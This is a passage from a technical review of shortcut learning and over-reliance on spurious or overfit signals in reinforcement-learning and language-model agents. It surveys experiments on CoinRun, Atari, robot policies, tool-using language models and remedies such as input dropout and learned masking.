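In another test, the two networks in an actor-critic agent learned different shortcuts. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall at the end of a CoinRun level. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases. A designer who inspected only the critic would have misjudged what the actor was following.

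### Colour or shape?

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a general preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and proposed a narrower explanation. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green grids, so the agent can use either to find a yellow line. Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to a yellow gem. They suggest that those agents had learned to detect the yellow line mainly through the green grid.

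On plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a red and a green line explained 56% of the variation in its choice between a red line and a yellow gem. These agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Agents trained the same way can therefore rely on different features, so a test of reliance on a predictor should cover several training runs.

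Ramanauskas and Şimşek also noticed that shrinking the original game's images made the line invisible about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. This difference may partly explain the original 89%.

### Searching for a wall colour

In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) built a shortcut into the object-search task described earlier. In their 20 training houses, kitchens always had red walls, bedrooms green and living rooms blue. An agent looking for a bed could therefore search for green walls instead of learning what a bedroom looks like.

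They then tested the agents in houses with new layouts. The table gives success rates before and after they repainted only the room containing the target. The second and third rows are for a different version of the agent, which suited the remedy they were testing.

| Agent | Usual wall colours | Target's room repainted |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 68% | 30% |
| Second version | 45% | 14% |
| Second version with the remedy | 39% | 30% |

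Success fell most when another room had the colour that the agent associated with its target. These episodes were also shorter, because the agent tended to go straight to the wrong room, search it and give up. When no room had that colour, the agent explored for longer. A false cue reduced success more than a missing one, so flipping a predictor's bit would test something different from hiding it.

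The remedy uses CLIP, a network that gives similar codes to images and to text that describes them. During training, Hoftijzer and colleagues took the difference between the codes for two phrases, such as "blue wall" and "green wall", and added it to the code for the camera image. This imitates repainting the walls without changing the simulator. The method slightly lowered success in ordinary houses, and it works only if the designer knows which feature is misleading.

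The houses were deliberately artificial. For example, all kitchens looked the same, and the researchers had removed windows and wall decorations. The experiment shows that an agent can learn this kind of shortcut, but not how often agents would learn it in more varied homes.

### Simplified Atari games

More recent work has looked for shortcuts that researchers did not deliberately introduce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2025) introduced HackAtari, a set of more than 220 variations on 33 Atari games. Most are meant to be no harder for people than the originals. For example, one variation of Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, stops all the cars.

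Pong is the clearest example of a shortcut. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can judge the ball's height from the paddle. Agents trained on the normal game play worse when the opponent is hidden or behaves differently. Saliency maps do not reveal the problem, because they highlight the ball as well as both paddles.

Delfosse and colleagues compared agents with people on 15 games, each with one variation. People practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, and their scores rose on 13 of the variations. Most agents' scores fell sharply. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn directly from the screen, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 variations. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels performed well under colour changes but still struggled with many rule changes.

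Delfosse and colleagues take these drops as evidence that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The evidence is convincing in Pong because changing one specific cue causes the failure. In other games, the agents may fail because the altered screen is unlike anything the network has processed before, which would be a loss of capability and not necessarily a sign of a shortcut. Each agent was a network trained on a single game, so the results are weak evidence about large pretrained models.

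### Camera angles in robot data

Large training sets do not remove the problem by themselves. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many datasets. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three of these policies picked up a Coke can. The spoon and can tasks came from different datasets, and the policies apparently relied on the scene's appearance rather than the instruction. Because the policies learned by imitating demonstrations, this is evidence about which features networks learn, not about the effect of rewards.

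If each dataset has its own tasks and camera angles, the angle reveals which tasks are possible. For two equally large datasets with nothing in common, Xing and colleagues measure the link between task and angle as

4/(C + 4),

where 1 means that either one fully determines the other. C is the total variety of tasks and angles within the two datasets, measured in bits. With one task and one angle in each dataset, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles in each, C is 8 and the link falls to ⅓.

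However, the angle still reveals which dataset an episode came from, no matter how varied each dataset is. Greater variety lowers the measure only because it adds information about the task that the angle does not reveal. Overlap between the datasets, by contrast, weakens the shortcut itself.

In an experiment with a real robot arm, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained policy π₀ on one object filmed from one angle and a second object filmed from another. When they swapped the angles, the policy succeeded only 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, raised the success rate to 75% and eliminated the shortcut behaviour. Generating artificial images of the first two objects from the missing angles instead raised it to 55%.

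More variety can also make generalization worse. In a simulation with ten tasks, increasing the number of camera angles from two to ten reduced success on new combinations of task and angle to zero, because each task had its own angle.

### From observations to a predictor's output

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to a predictor's output by adding separate spurious inputs to the pole-balancing task. A version of PPO that ignores these inputs by construction closed at least 99.8% of the resulting performance gap. For an auxiliary predictor, this would amount to removing it.

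Agents in CoinRun and the coloured houses learned the shortcut even though it earned no more reward in training than the intended behaviour could have. Following an overfit predictor does earn more reward in training, so there is even more reason to expect agents to rely on it. The Sonic agents learned from a timer that fills only a small part of the screen, so agents can use even a small signal.

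The overfit bit might do less harm after training, though, because it is right on 60% of new scenes, whereas green walls can lead an agent to the wrong room every time. The remedies are also less likely to transfer, because the photograph, unlike the visible coin and the robot's instructions, is not fully reliable.

Policy confounding can make an agent rely too much on a predictor even when the predictor has memorised nothing. Suppose an object detector is right on 95% of the views along a robot's usual route and on 60% of other views. If the robot spends 98% of its training on that route, the detector will seem about 94% accurate. The robot may rely on it just as much when a closed door forces a detour. Cross-fitting would not correct this, because the held-out predictions would come from the same familiar views.

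## Experiments on language-model agents: cues and hints

Language-model agents often decide when to use a tool such as a search engine. A shortcut can therefore affect both whether an agent calls a tool and how it uses the output.

### A meaningless tag

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual and 500 mathematical questions. The agent could search the web or run Python code, and it received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training used GRPO for 30 steps of 64 questions, so the agent saw each question about twice. It made eight attempts each time.

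In each run, every question of one kind had the same tag attached. Three tags suggested searching: a made-up web-index number, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between two markers, a format common in systems that retrieve documents. Three others suggested programming: the header of a code notebook, the first line of a Python script, and the word "code" in brackets.

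Such a tag is an uninformative signal, because the question itself already shows whether it is factual or mathematical. To find out whether the agent used the tag anyway, Yang and colleagues gave it each test question twice and calculated

effect of the tag = tool-call rate with the tag − tool-call rate without it.

This measures reliance in only one decision. The researchers applied it to cases where the tool was not needed, such as searches on mathematical questions. The table shows the results for agents that had seen search-like tags on the factual questions. The mathematical training questions came from DeepMath. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that the agents had not trained on.

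| Tag | Search rate on DeepMath, with and without tag | Search rate on GSM8K, with and without tag |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index number | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
| Answer format | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |
| "Reference" | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |

The largest increase in search rate was 39.2 percentage points, on GSM8K with the web-index number. For agents that had trained on the same questions without tags, adding a tag at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this effect. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points in the GSM8K case, because the agent could ignore what it found and still solve the problem.

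The reward neither encouraged the agent to use the tag nor did much to discourage it. When a search led to a correct answer on a tagged factual question, the update could strengthen the link between searching and anything in the prompt, including the tag. Training included no tagged mathematical questions to weaken that link, and unneeded searches carried no penalty.

Yang and colleagues then added exceptions, testing only the answer-format tag. When all tagged training questions were factual, the tag raised the search rate on DeepMath by 21.7 points. When 90% or 80% were factual, the increase was about 12 points. At 70% it was zero, and at 60% and 50% it was 1.4 and 2.1 points, about as much as for an agent trained without the tag. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the sharp drop between 80% and 70% may occur at a different point with other tags or even in other runs.

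In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of levels made agents pursue it much more reliably, but here an exception rate of 20% left more than half of the effect. This is probably because agents lose reward when they run past a coin but not when they search unnecessarily.

### Does competence create the shortcut?

The code-like tags had much less effect when Yang and colleagues attached them to the mathematical questions. The agent had also learned much less on those questions. During training, its accuracy on mathematical validation questions stayed between 45% and 50%, while its accuracy on factual ones rose from about 45% to 75%. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent forms a shortcut to a tool only after it has learned to use that tool reliably.

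The tags' meaning could also explain the difference, so the researchers swapped the two sets of tags. The table gives the range of effects in each case across three tags and two test sets.

| Tagged questions in training | Search-like tags | Code-like tags |
|---|---|---|
| Factual (well learned) | Searches rose by 7.7 to 39.2 points | Searches rose by 0.0 to 3.5 points |
| Mathematical (poorly learned) | Python calls changed by −1.2 to +2.2 points | Python calls changed by −0.3 to +5.2 points |

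Only search-like tags on factual questions had a clear effect. The last cell shows a difference of 5.2 points, but the agent mostly did not learn this from training with the tag, because the same tag raised Python calls by 4.1 points in an agent that had never trained with it. The meaning of a tag therefore matters, since a tag that suggested programming did not become a strong cue for searching even though it accompanied every factual question.

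The evidence that competence matters is weaker. Yang and colleagues ran each condition with one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that maze agents differing only in their seed can rely on different features. The gap between the first cell and the other three is too consistent to be chance alone, but the agent learned only one of the two tasks well, and the tasks also differed in other ways. On factual questions without tags, training raised test accuracy from 25% to 55%, so searching apparently earned a lot of extra reward. On DeepMath, the untrained model already scored 58%, and training did not improve its score. The agent may have formed no shortcut to Python because Python calls earned it little extra reward, regardless of its competence. Training on mathematical problems that the model can solve only with code would help to separate these explanations.

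### A penalty for unneeded calls

To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues changed the reward to

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unneeded tool calls).

A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each tool call was needed, based on the question, the tool and the agent's input to the tool. It had to count a call as needed only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool. A correct answer after two unneeded searches therefore earned no reward.

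With this reward, the search rate on mathematical questions was at most 0.3%, with or without a tag. Accuracy on tagged questions was usually higher than for an agent trained without tags, and never more than 3.8 points lower. These results cover only mathematical questions, where the agent should not search, so they don't show whether the penalty also discouraged useful searches on factual questions.

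The judge can help because each question shows that the tag is useless. But an overfit classifier's output is useful on the training scenes, so a judge that looked at one training scene at a time would have no reason to object to it.

### Hints that disappear

A hint, unlike a tag, contains information that helps the agent solve the problem, but only in training. The bound by Xia and colleagues in the earlier two-door example used ρ, which they call *hint reliance*. It measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the hint makes a model's correct attempts. It is 0 if the hint doesn't change the probability of those attempts and 2.3 if it makes each of them ten times as likely.

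The bound comes from an exact formula. If p_h is the success rate with the hint and p the rate without it,

ρ = ln(p_h / p) + D,

where D is never negative and measures how much the hint changes which correct solutions the model tends to write. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) Dropping D gives the bound, p ≥ p_h × e^(−ρ).

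If the model succeeds 80% of the time with a hint and its reliance is 1, its success rate without the hint is at least 0.8 × e^(−1), or about 29%. If D is 0.31, for example, the rate is 40%, because part of the reliance comes from the hint steering the model towards one correct method over another. The bound compares one model with and without the hint at one moment, and doesn't predict how much the model will improve by training on hinted attempts.

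HiLL trains a second model to write hints. The hints are used only when all eight of the main model's attempts at a question fail, since GRPO gets no learning signal from these attempts. The second model takes the question, a failed attempt and the reference solution, and generates four hints. The main model makes eight new attempts with each hint. A hint scores well if these attempts are likely to include both successes and failures, and if reliance on the hint is low. The attempts made with the highest-scoring hint then replace the failed ones.

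In practice, HiLL divides each attempt's reliance on the hint by the attempt's length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, which weakens the connection to the bound. With the paper's settings, a reliance of 0.1 per token cuts a hint's score by about 28%, but over 500 tokens it adds up to a total reliance of 50, for which the bound guarantees practically nothing. The score can still rank hints by how much the attempts depend on them.

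### When to give a hint

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, let a model write its own hints. It sees the reference solution and turns it into a plan that describes the procedure. Their method, SAGE, has four levels of hint, from none at level 0 to the most detailed at level 3, and handles each question as follows:

1. The model makes a group of attempts without a hint.
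2. If at least one succeeds, training uses that group.
3. If all fail, the model writes a hint at the next level and tries again, up to level 3.

The model practises without hints on every question it can sometimes solve alone. As it improved, it needed hints on fewer questions. A faster version sets the hint level only once per pass through the data, raising it for questions where the model's success rate was below 35% in the previous pass.

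Xia and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary GRPO on the same 15,000 training problems. The table gives average percent accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. No model received hints in these tests.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| GRPO without hints | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| GRPO with hints from GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 41.0 |
| SAGE | 23.9 | 42.3 |
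| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 |

Training with hints from the much stronger GPT-5.2 did no better than GRPO. Liao and colleagues suggest that those hints may have revealed too much, although the training method also mixed hinted and unhinted attempts differently. HiLL's reliance penalty added 0.9 points for one model and 1.5 for the other. Without the penalty, reliance on hints rose steadily during training and the hints became longer.

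For one geometry problem, the penalised hint-writer produced an 18-word hint to express the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate that parameter. The unpenalised hint-writer produced a 108-word hint that set up the coordinates and equations. The longer hint led to more correct attempts (38% against 13%), but it also contained more of the solution.

These gains are modest, and HiLL's training steps took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as GRPO's. Ordinary GRPO might close part of the gap if given the same computing time.

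Short hints also worked better than more explicit plans in *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents to fix bugs in real software. Hints of about one sentence helped the agents solve training tasks that they had failed, and the agents then learned from their successful attempts. On new tasks without hints, one model's success rate rose from 43.0% to 51.2%, compared with 45.6% for a method that gave more explicit plans. This learning was supervised, so the results are only indirect evidence about training on rewards.

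### When search results are useless

In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test of whether an agent learns to ignore a worthless signal. They used PPO to train a Qwen2.5-7B model to answer questions with a search engine. In one run, the engine returned random Wikipedia passages, and the agent quickly learned to stop searching. With BM25, which matches words, the agent searched more and more often, apparently to make up for poor results. With E5, a better engine that matches meanings, it searched moderately often. Average accuracy was 24.1% with random passages, 35.2% with BM25 and 43.0% with the best version of E5.

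So an agent can learn from its rewards that a source is worthless. But the search agent could avoid the random passages by not searching, whereas the two-door agent sees its bit in every scene. Once the search agent had stopped searching, it could not discover whether the search engine had improved. Asmar and Kochenderfer's agents had the same problem when they had to ask for each suggestion.

An agent can also learn too much distrust. *SOAR* (2026) replaced the correct search results with misleading ones in 5% of training examples, chosen because the model could answer them from memory. An agent trained with a standard method then fabricated information 18.2% of the time, up from 16.1%, and the rate rose by a similar amount with a second method. The paper interprets this as a few bad results making the agents distrust search in general and fall back on unreliable memory. With the paper's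 own method, which gives more precise credit for the use of sources, the rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

*Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) points out that when the searchable collection lacks the documents needed for a question, a model may still earn the reward by guessing from memory, which adds noise to what it learns about searching. Rewarding these guesses can also encourage the model to keep guessing.

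Failures are easier for agents to handle when the tool reports them. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), tools randomly returned an error message during training. A small model's test performance stayed fairly stable when up to 5% of calls failed and got worse at high failure rates. Because an error message makes the failure obvious, this experiment tests whether an agent can work around a failure, not whether it can recognise a wrong answer.

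### Plausible but wrong tool results

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models plausible but wrong tool results. In one test, they edited real search results to replace the correct answer with a similar but wrong one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. On average, the models repeated the wrong answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. The second figure is better evidence of overreliance, because relying on the search is reasonable when a model can't answer the question alone. Four larger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, repeated the wrong answer about half of the time overall, and 33% to 40% of the time on questions they could answer alone.

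In another test, a code tool returned wrong results for arithmetic problems. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a wrong result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%. Much of this loss looks like what Hüyük and colleagues call decision regret, because the models had the right answer but did not use it.

Across six models, the average adoption rate for a wrong value was 40.2% when it came from the code tool and 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could call the tool again, so trust alone may not explain the gap.

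Yang, Song and colleagues then used GRPO to train three models on a mixture of correct and corrupted search results, rewarding correct answers. The table shows how often the models adopted wrong search results on the test questions.

| Model | Before training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 83.1% | 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% | 68.1% |

Training therefore did not reliably teach the models to discount wrong results, possibly because a plausible wrong result looks much like a correct one. If a model does not know the answer, it can learn from the reward how often search is right overall, but not which results to reject. The mixture also rewarded the models for following correct results. DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, did slightly better when the preferred response did not adopt the wrong result. It lowered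 adoption in all three models, but by at most 4.7 points.

### Irrelevant text

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added unrelated documents, unrelated chat histories or misleading passages written for each question to 11 sets of tasks. Even unrelated documents lowered the average scores of the seven models they tested by 8% to 64%. A model that could use tools and plan in several steps scored higher than the plain model on clean questions, but lower once they added the distracting text.

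They trained three models with GRPO on questions containing such text. One version rewarded only correct answers, and another also rewarded the model for copying or paraphrasing the useful part of its input before answering. The table averages scores with misleading passages using a harmonic mean, which low scores pull down strongly.

| Model | Before | Reward for correct answers | Added reward for finding the useful text |
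|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Rewarding correct answers helped the two smaller models considerably and the largest one very little. Some of the gain may reflect better general problem-solving, since Qwen3-4B's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 14.4 to 27.2. With the added reward, the share of reasoning traces in which distracting text misled the model fell steadily during training, which is more direct evidence that it learned to discount irrelevant text.

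Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to what each reward depends on. A model receives the same reward for its final answer whether it used the right passage or remembered the answer, so this reward gives it little incentive to read carefully.

### Classifiers as tools

The tools in *Mind the Tool Failures* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) are the closest match to an auxiliary predictor. The agent sees a chest X-ray, can call several pretrained classifiers, and gives a probability that a certain disease is present. Training uses GRPO with a reward of

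1 − (p − y)²,

where p is the agent's probability and y is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if not. If the agent copies a classifier's 0.9 and the disease is absent, it earns 0.19. On average, this reward is highest when p matches the true frequency, so it does not push the agent towards unlimited confidence as a plain reward for correct choices does.

The agent also earns 0.1 for being right when most of the classifiers it called are wrong, and loses 0.1 for being wrong when most are right. During training, it sees more of the cases where the classifiers disagree. Gan and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 7.5%, and the agent outperformed each individual classifier.

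Whether overfitting affects such a system depends on the classifiers' training data. The agent trained on the official training images of CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two collections that developers also commonly use to train chest X-ray classifiers. A classifier trained on those images would give the agent in-sample predictions. It would also disagree with the correct labels less often than it would on new patients, so the sampling would miss some of the kinds of cases it gets wrong in practice. Four of the six test sets for diagnosis came from other sources, and the gains there suggest that any over-trust in the classifiers was not severe. Comparing agents trained on in-sample and held-out classifier outputs would measure that over-trust.

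### Tag, hint and overfit classifier

The three signals differ in what they add during training and in what happens to them later.

| Signal | Adds information in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | No | Still present, but also appears on other kinds of question |
| Hint | Yes | Absent |
| Overfit classifier's bit | Yes | Still present, but less accurate |

The tag shows that an agent can learn to rely on a signal that adds nothing, at least when this doesn't lower its reward. An agent choosing between the two doors loses reward if it follows a random bit that contradicts a good photograph, so training should discourage this more strongly. Consistent with this, the agent that received random passages stopped searching.

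During training, a hint resembles the overfit bit because using either one earns more reward. After training, the hint is gone, so the agent can't follow it and fails only where it never learned to succeed without it. The bit is still there and looks the same as before, so the agent can keep following it. Applying SAGE's practice without hints to a two-door agent would teach it to read its photographs, but it could still prefer the bit whenever the bit was present.

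Jin, Yoon and colleagues also tested what happens when a useful signal gets worse. An agent trained with the best version of the E5 search engine scored 42.4% on a small set of multi-step questions, and 31.2% when BM25 replaced it. An agent trained with BM25 scored 28.0%, so training with the better engine did no visible harm. A search agent can check whether a passage answers its question and search again if it doesn't, but a single bit from a classifier has no content to check.

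## Intervention studies: measuring and reducing reliance

A designer can measure an agent's reliance on a signal by changing the signal and watching what the agent does.

### Four tests of a trained agent

The designer can hide the signal, shuffle it between episodes, flip it, or replace it with the correct answer. The table shows the results of these tests for three agents in the two-door task on new scenes, where the photograph is right 75% of the time and the bit is right 60% of the time. The scores are calculated from those accuracies, not taken from a published experiment.

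| Test | Follows the bit, can read photographs | Follows the bit, cannot read photographs | Ignores the bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit unchanged | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Bit hidden | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Bit shuffled | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Bit flipped | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Bit always correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Hiding the bit is the only intervention that separates the two agents that follow it, but its result is also the hardest to trust. The table assumes that a hidden bit gives the network no information. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, a study of agents that send each other messages, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) warn that setting messages to zero can make a network fail even if the messages contain no useful information. The agent's score may therefore fall only because it has never seen the signal missing. Also, if 1 stands for left and 0 for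 right, a zero points to the right-hand door instead of hiding the bit.

Lowe and colleagues recommend training one agent with the channel and another without it. In the two-door task, the agent trained without the bit would score 0.75 on new scenes and the one trained with it 0.60, which would show directly that including the bit did harm. This comparison takes a second training run and doesn't measure how much either agent relies on any given input.

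Shuffling gives each scene the bit from another scene, so the network still receives familiar values. An agent can rely entirely on the bit and still lose little score when it is shuffled. The agents that follow the bit lose only 0.10, because the bit was of little use on new scenes. If the bit were a coin flip, they would lose nothing, even though it decides every choice they make. Counting changed actions avoids this problem, because an agent that always follows the bit changes doors whenever shuffling changes the bit, which happens in about half of the scenes.

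Shuffling can also create impossible inputs. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the example of a shuffled dataset that contains retired children, and restricts the shuffling to keep the new data closer to the original. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that a sound measure of a feature's importance requires training at least one more model. Shuffling a two-door bit doesn't create impossible inputs, because the bit both agrees and disagrees with the photograph during training. But shuffling an object detector's output between images could pair a "chair" detection with an image of an empty floor.

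Flipping the bit measures reliance most directly, because it changes the bit in every scene. Lowe and colleagues propose a more general measure for signals with many values, the *causal influence of communication*. For each scene, it holds the agent's own evidence fixed, varies the message m, and calculates how much the message reveals about the action a:

Σ p(a, m) log₂ [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))].

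If the two-door bit points left and right equally often, the result is 1 for an agent that always follows the bit and 0 for one that ignores it.

The calculation has to happen within each scene, before averaging. Suppose half the photographs are mirror images and the bit reveals which. An agent that uses the bit correctly will open each door half the time, whatever the bit's value. The bit and the action will therefore look unrelated across scenes, even though flipping the bit changes the agent's choice in every scene.

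Researchers can also mistakenly infer reliance where there is little or none. In simple two-player games, Lowe and colleagues found that one agent's messages were correlated with its own next action, as if it were announcing its plans. The correlation was about as strong when they replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it (0.198 against 0.202 in the smallest games). In 89% to 99.9% of games, depending on their size, changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent. Yet the network's weights on the messages were about as large as its weights on the game's payoffs, so large weights are not evidence of reliance either.

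Even a flipping test needs a baseline, which is how often the agent's choice should change when the bit flips. Suppose again that the photographs' reliability is spread evenly from 50% to 100%. An agent trained with a bit that was 98% accurate changes its choice in 96% of scenes when the bit flips. If the bit is now 60% accurate, the agent should change its choice in only 20% of scenes, and the 76-point difference is over-trust.

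Replacing the bit with the correct answer, as in giving the navigation robots true labels, measures only how much the predictor's mistakes lower the score. But a score below 1.00 shows that the agent sometimes goes against the bit.

### Dropping inputs during training

If an agent sometimes trains without an input, it has to learn to act without it. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, developed a version called Sensor Dropout for a simulated racing car. The car had a camera, a laser range finder, and measurements of its own motion and position. Training worked as follows:

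1. Choose at random one of the seven combinations that keep at least one sensor.
2. Set the features from the other sensors to zero.
3. Multiply the remaining features by the total number of features divided by the number that remain.
4. Choose an action from these features and learn from the reward as usual.

The third step keeps the total input to the next layer roughly constant. The camera supplied 87.9% of the features, so without the camera, the remaining features were scaled up about eightfold.

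When Liu, Siravuru and colleagues added noise to the sensors, the score of a policy trained with Sensor Dropout fell by 9.8%. The score of their baseline fell by 51.7%, but that baseline combined three separately trained single-sensor policies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout. For a more direct comparison, they measured the ratio of the policy's sensitivity to one group of sensors to its sensitivity to another, where 1 means equal sensitivity. Sensor Dropout reduced this ratio from 1.65 to 1.28 with one training algorithm and from 1.46 to 1.17 with another. It also slightly lowered the final training score with all sensors working.

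Equal sensitivity to all inputs is useful if any sensor might fail, but an agent whose inputs differ in accuracy should give more weight to the more accurate ones.

Message-dropout is closer to the case of an auxiliary predictor, because it never drops the agent's own observation. Kim, Cho and Sung (2019), in *Message-Dropout*, tested it in a game where six or eight pursuers have to surround two targets. Each pursuer sent its observation to the others, and each message had a fixed probability of being dropped during training. A probability of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best, beating both full communication and none. With eight pursuers, full communication did worse than no communication, although the messages contained useful information. Also dropping the agent's own observation slowed learning.

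Kim and colleagues then broke communication links after training. With half of the links broken, agents trained with dropout, who had occasionally practiced without messages, did best. With all of the links broken, they still did better than agents trained on full communication, but worse than agents that had never received messages.

Other multi-agent experiments had similar results. In *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020), agents trained with 25% of messages missing were substantially more robust to missing messages later. *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that random dropping helped most when communication was poor, and treated its use as a setting to tune for each task.

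An experiment on a real robot shows how poor tuning can hurt performance. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to imitate demonstrations of six tasks, such as closing a zip and folding a towel. Their method uses the network's attention weights to estimate which input the network depends on most (images, instructions or motor currents) and drops that input. The dropping rate rises to 60% and returns to zero before training ends. The table gives successes in 30 attempts, and its second column shows the results when the robot lost all camera input 10% of the time.

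| Training | All inputs present | Intermittent camera loss |
|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 14 | 2 |
| Drop the dominant input | 15 | 15 |
| Drop a random input | 4 | not tested |

Random dropping nearly ruined the policy even when every input was present. That version also lacked an extra loss term that spreads attention across the inputs, so the choice of which input to drop may not explain the whole difference between random and targeted dropping. Targeted dropping also did worse than no dropping at closing the zip, failing in all five attempts compared with two of five, though individual results are uncertain with so few attempts per task.

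### What dropping does to an overfit bit

If training hides the two-door bit in 20% of scenes and marks it as missing, the agent has an incentive to learn to read photographs. By the earlier calculation for supervised networks, a bit that is right 98% of the time leaves 8% of the gradient towards using the photograph. Hiding the bit in 20% of scenes raises that to about 26%.

But when the bit is present, it is still right 98% of the time in training, so the best policy still follows it, and the agent still scores 0.60 on new scenes. Dropping the bit turns the agent in the table of tests that cannot read photographs into the one that can. The designer can now switch the bit off and get 0.75, but the agent relies on the bit as much as before when it is visible.

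The result is different if training replaces the bit with a random one without signaling the change. Replacing it in more than about 48% of scenes lowers its accuracy below the photograph's 75%, and replacing it in 79% lowers it to 60%, its accuracy on new scenes. This works because the bit is then as accurate in training as it is on new scenes, so the designer has to know the held-out accuracy to choose how much noise to add. The noise also spreads errors evenly across scenes, while a real classifier probably makes more of its errors on difficult ones.

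### Learning what to hide

Instead of dropping inputs at random, a network can learn which ones the task does not need. Tomar, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance is Bliss*, call their version *information gating*. A second network looks at the image x and produces a mask g, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The main network receives

g × x + (1 − g) × noise,

so a mask value of 1 leaves a pixel intact and 0 replaces it with noise. Both networks train to minimise

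task loss + λ × (sum of the mask values).

The mask hides every pixel that does not reduce the task loss enough to outweigh the penalty for showing it, which has strength λ. The mask hides everything if λ is too large and nothing if λ is too small.

The experiment used recordings of a simulated running cheetah with unrelated videos in the background. The main network first learned to infer which action led from one image to a later one. A small policy then learned to imitate an expert from the resulting features. The test had no background videos. The table gives the average return over three runs for each of three levels of distraction.

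| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 42.6 | 29.5 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary dropout | 11.8 | 73.3 | 5.9 |
| Information bottleneck | 97.1 | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| Random masks | 21.0 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Learned masks | 176.2 | 97.0 | 44.8 |

With expert data, learned masks gave the best results at every distraction level. With recordings of a less skilled policy and the hardest distractions, agents using masks scored only 3.0, compared with 10.7 without them. When Tomar and colleagues trained with Q-learning instead, masks raised the average return from 12.9 to 40.2, though the return stayed near 5 at the hardest level. They acknowledge that the method does not match performance without distractions, perhaps because some background shows around the edges of the masks.

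Later methods refine the idea. *MaDi* (2023) learns masks for a robot arm that has to reach a target while random videos play behind it, and reports that the additional network delays learning only slightly. *DeGuV* (2025) uses depth measurements to help mask distractions and learns its masks by minimising errors in predicted returns.

Gating should hide an uninformative bit, because the bit never reduces the task loss. But it would probably keep an overfit bit and hide the photograph, because the overfit bit greatly reduces the training loss and showing it adds a much smaller penalty than showing thousands of pixels. This could make over-trust worse, though none of these experiments tested that case.

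### Filtering noise features

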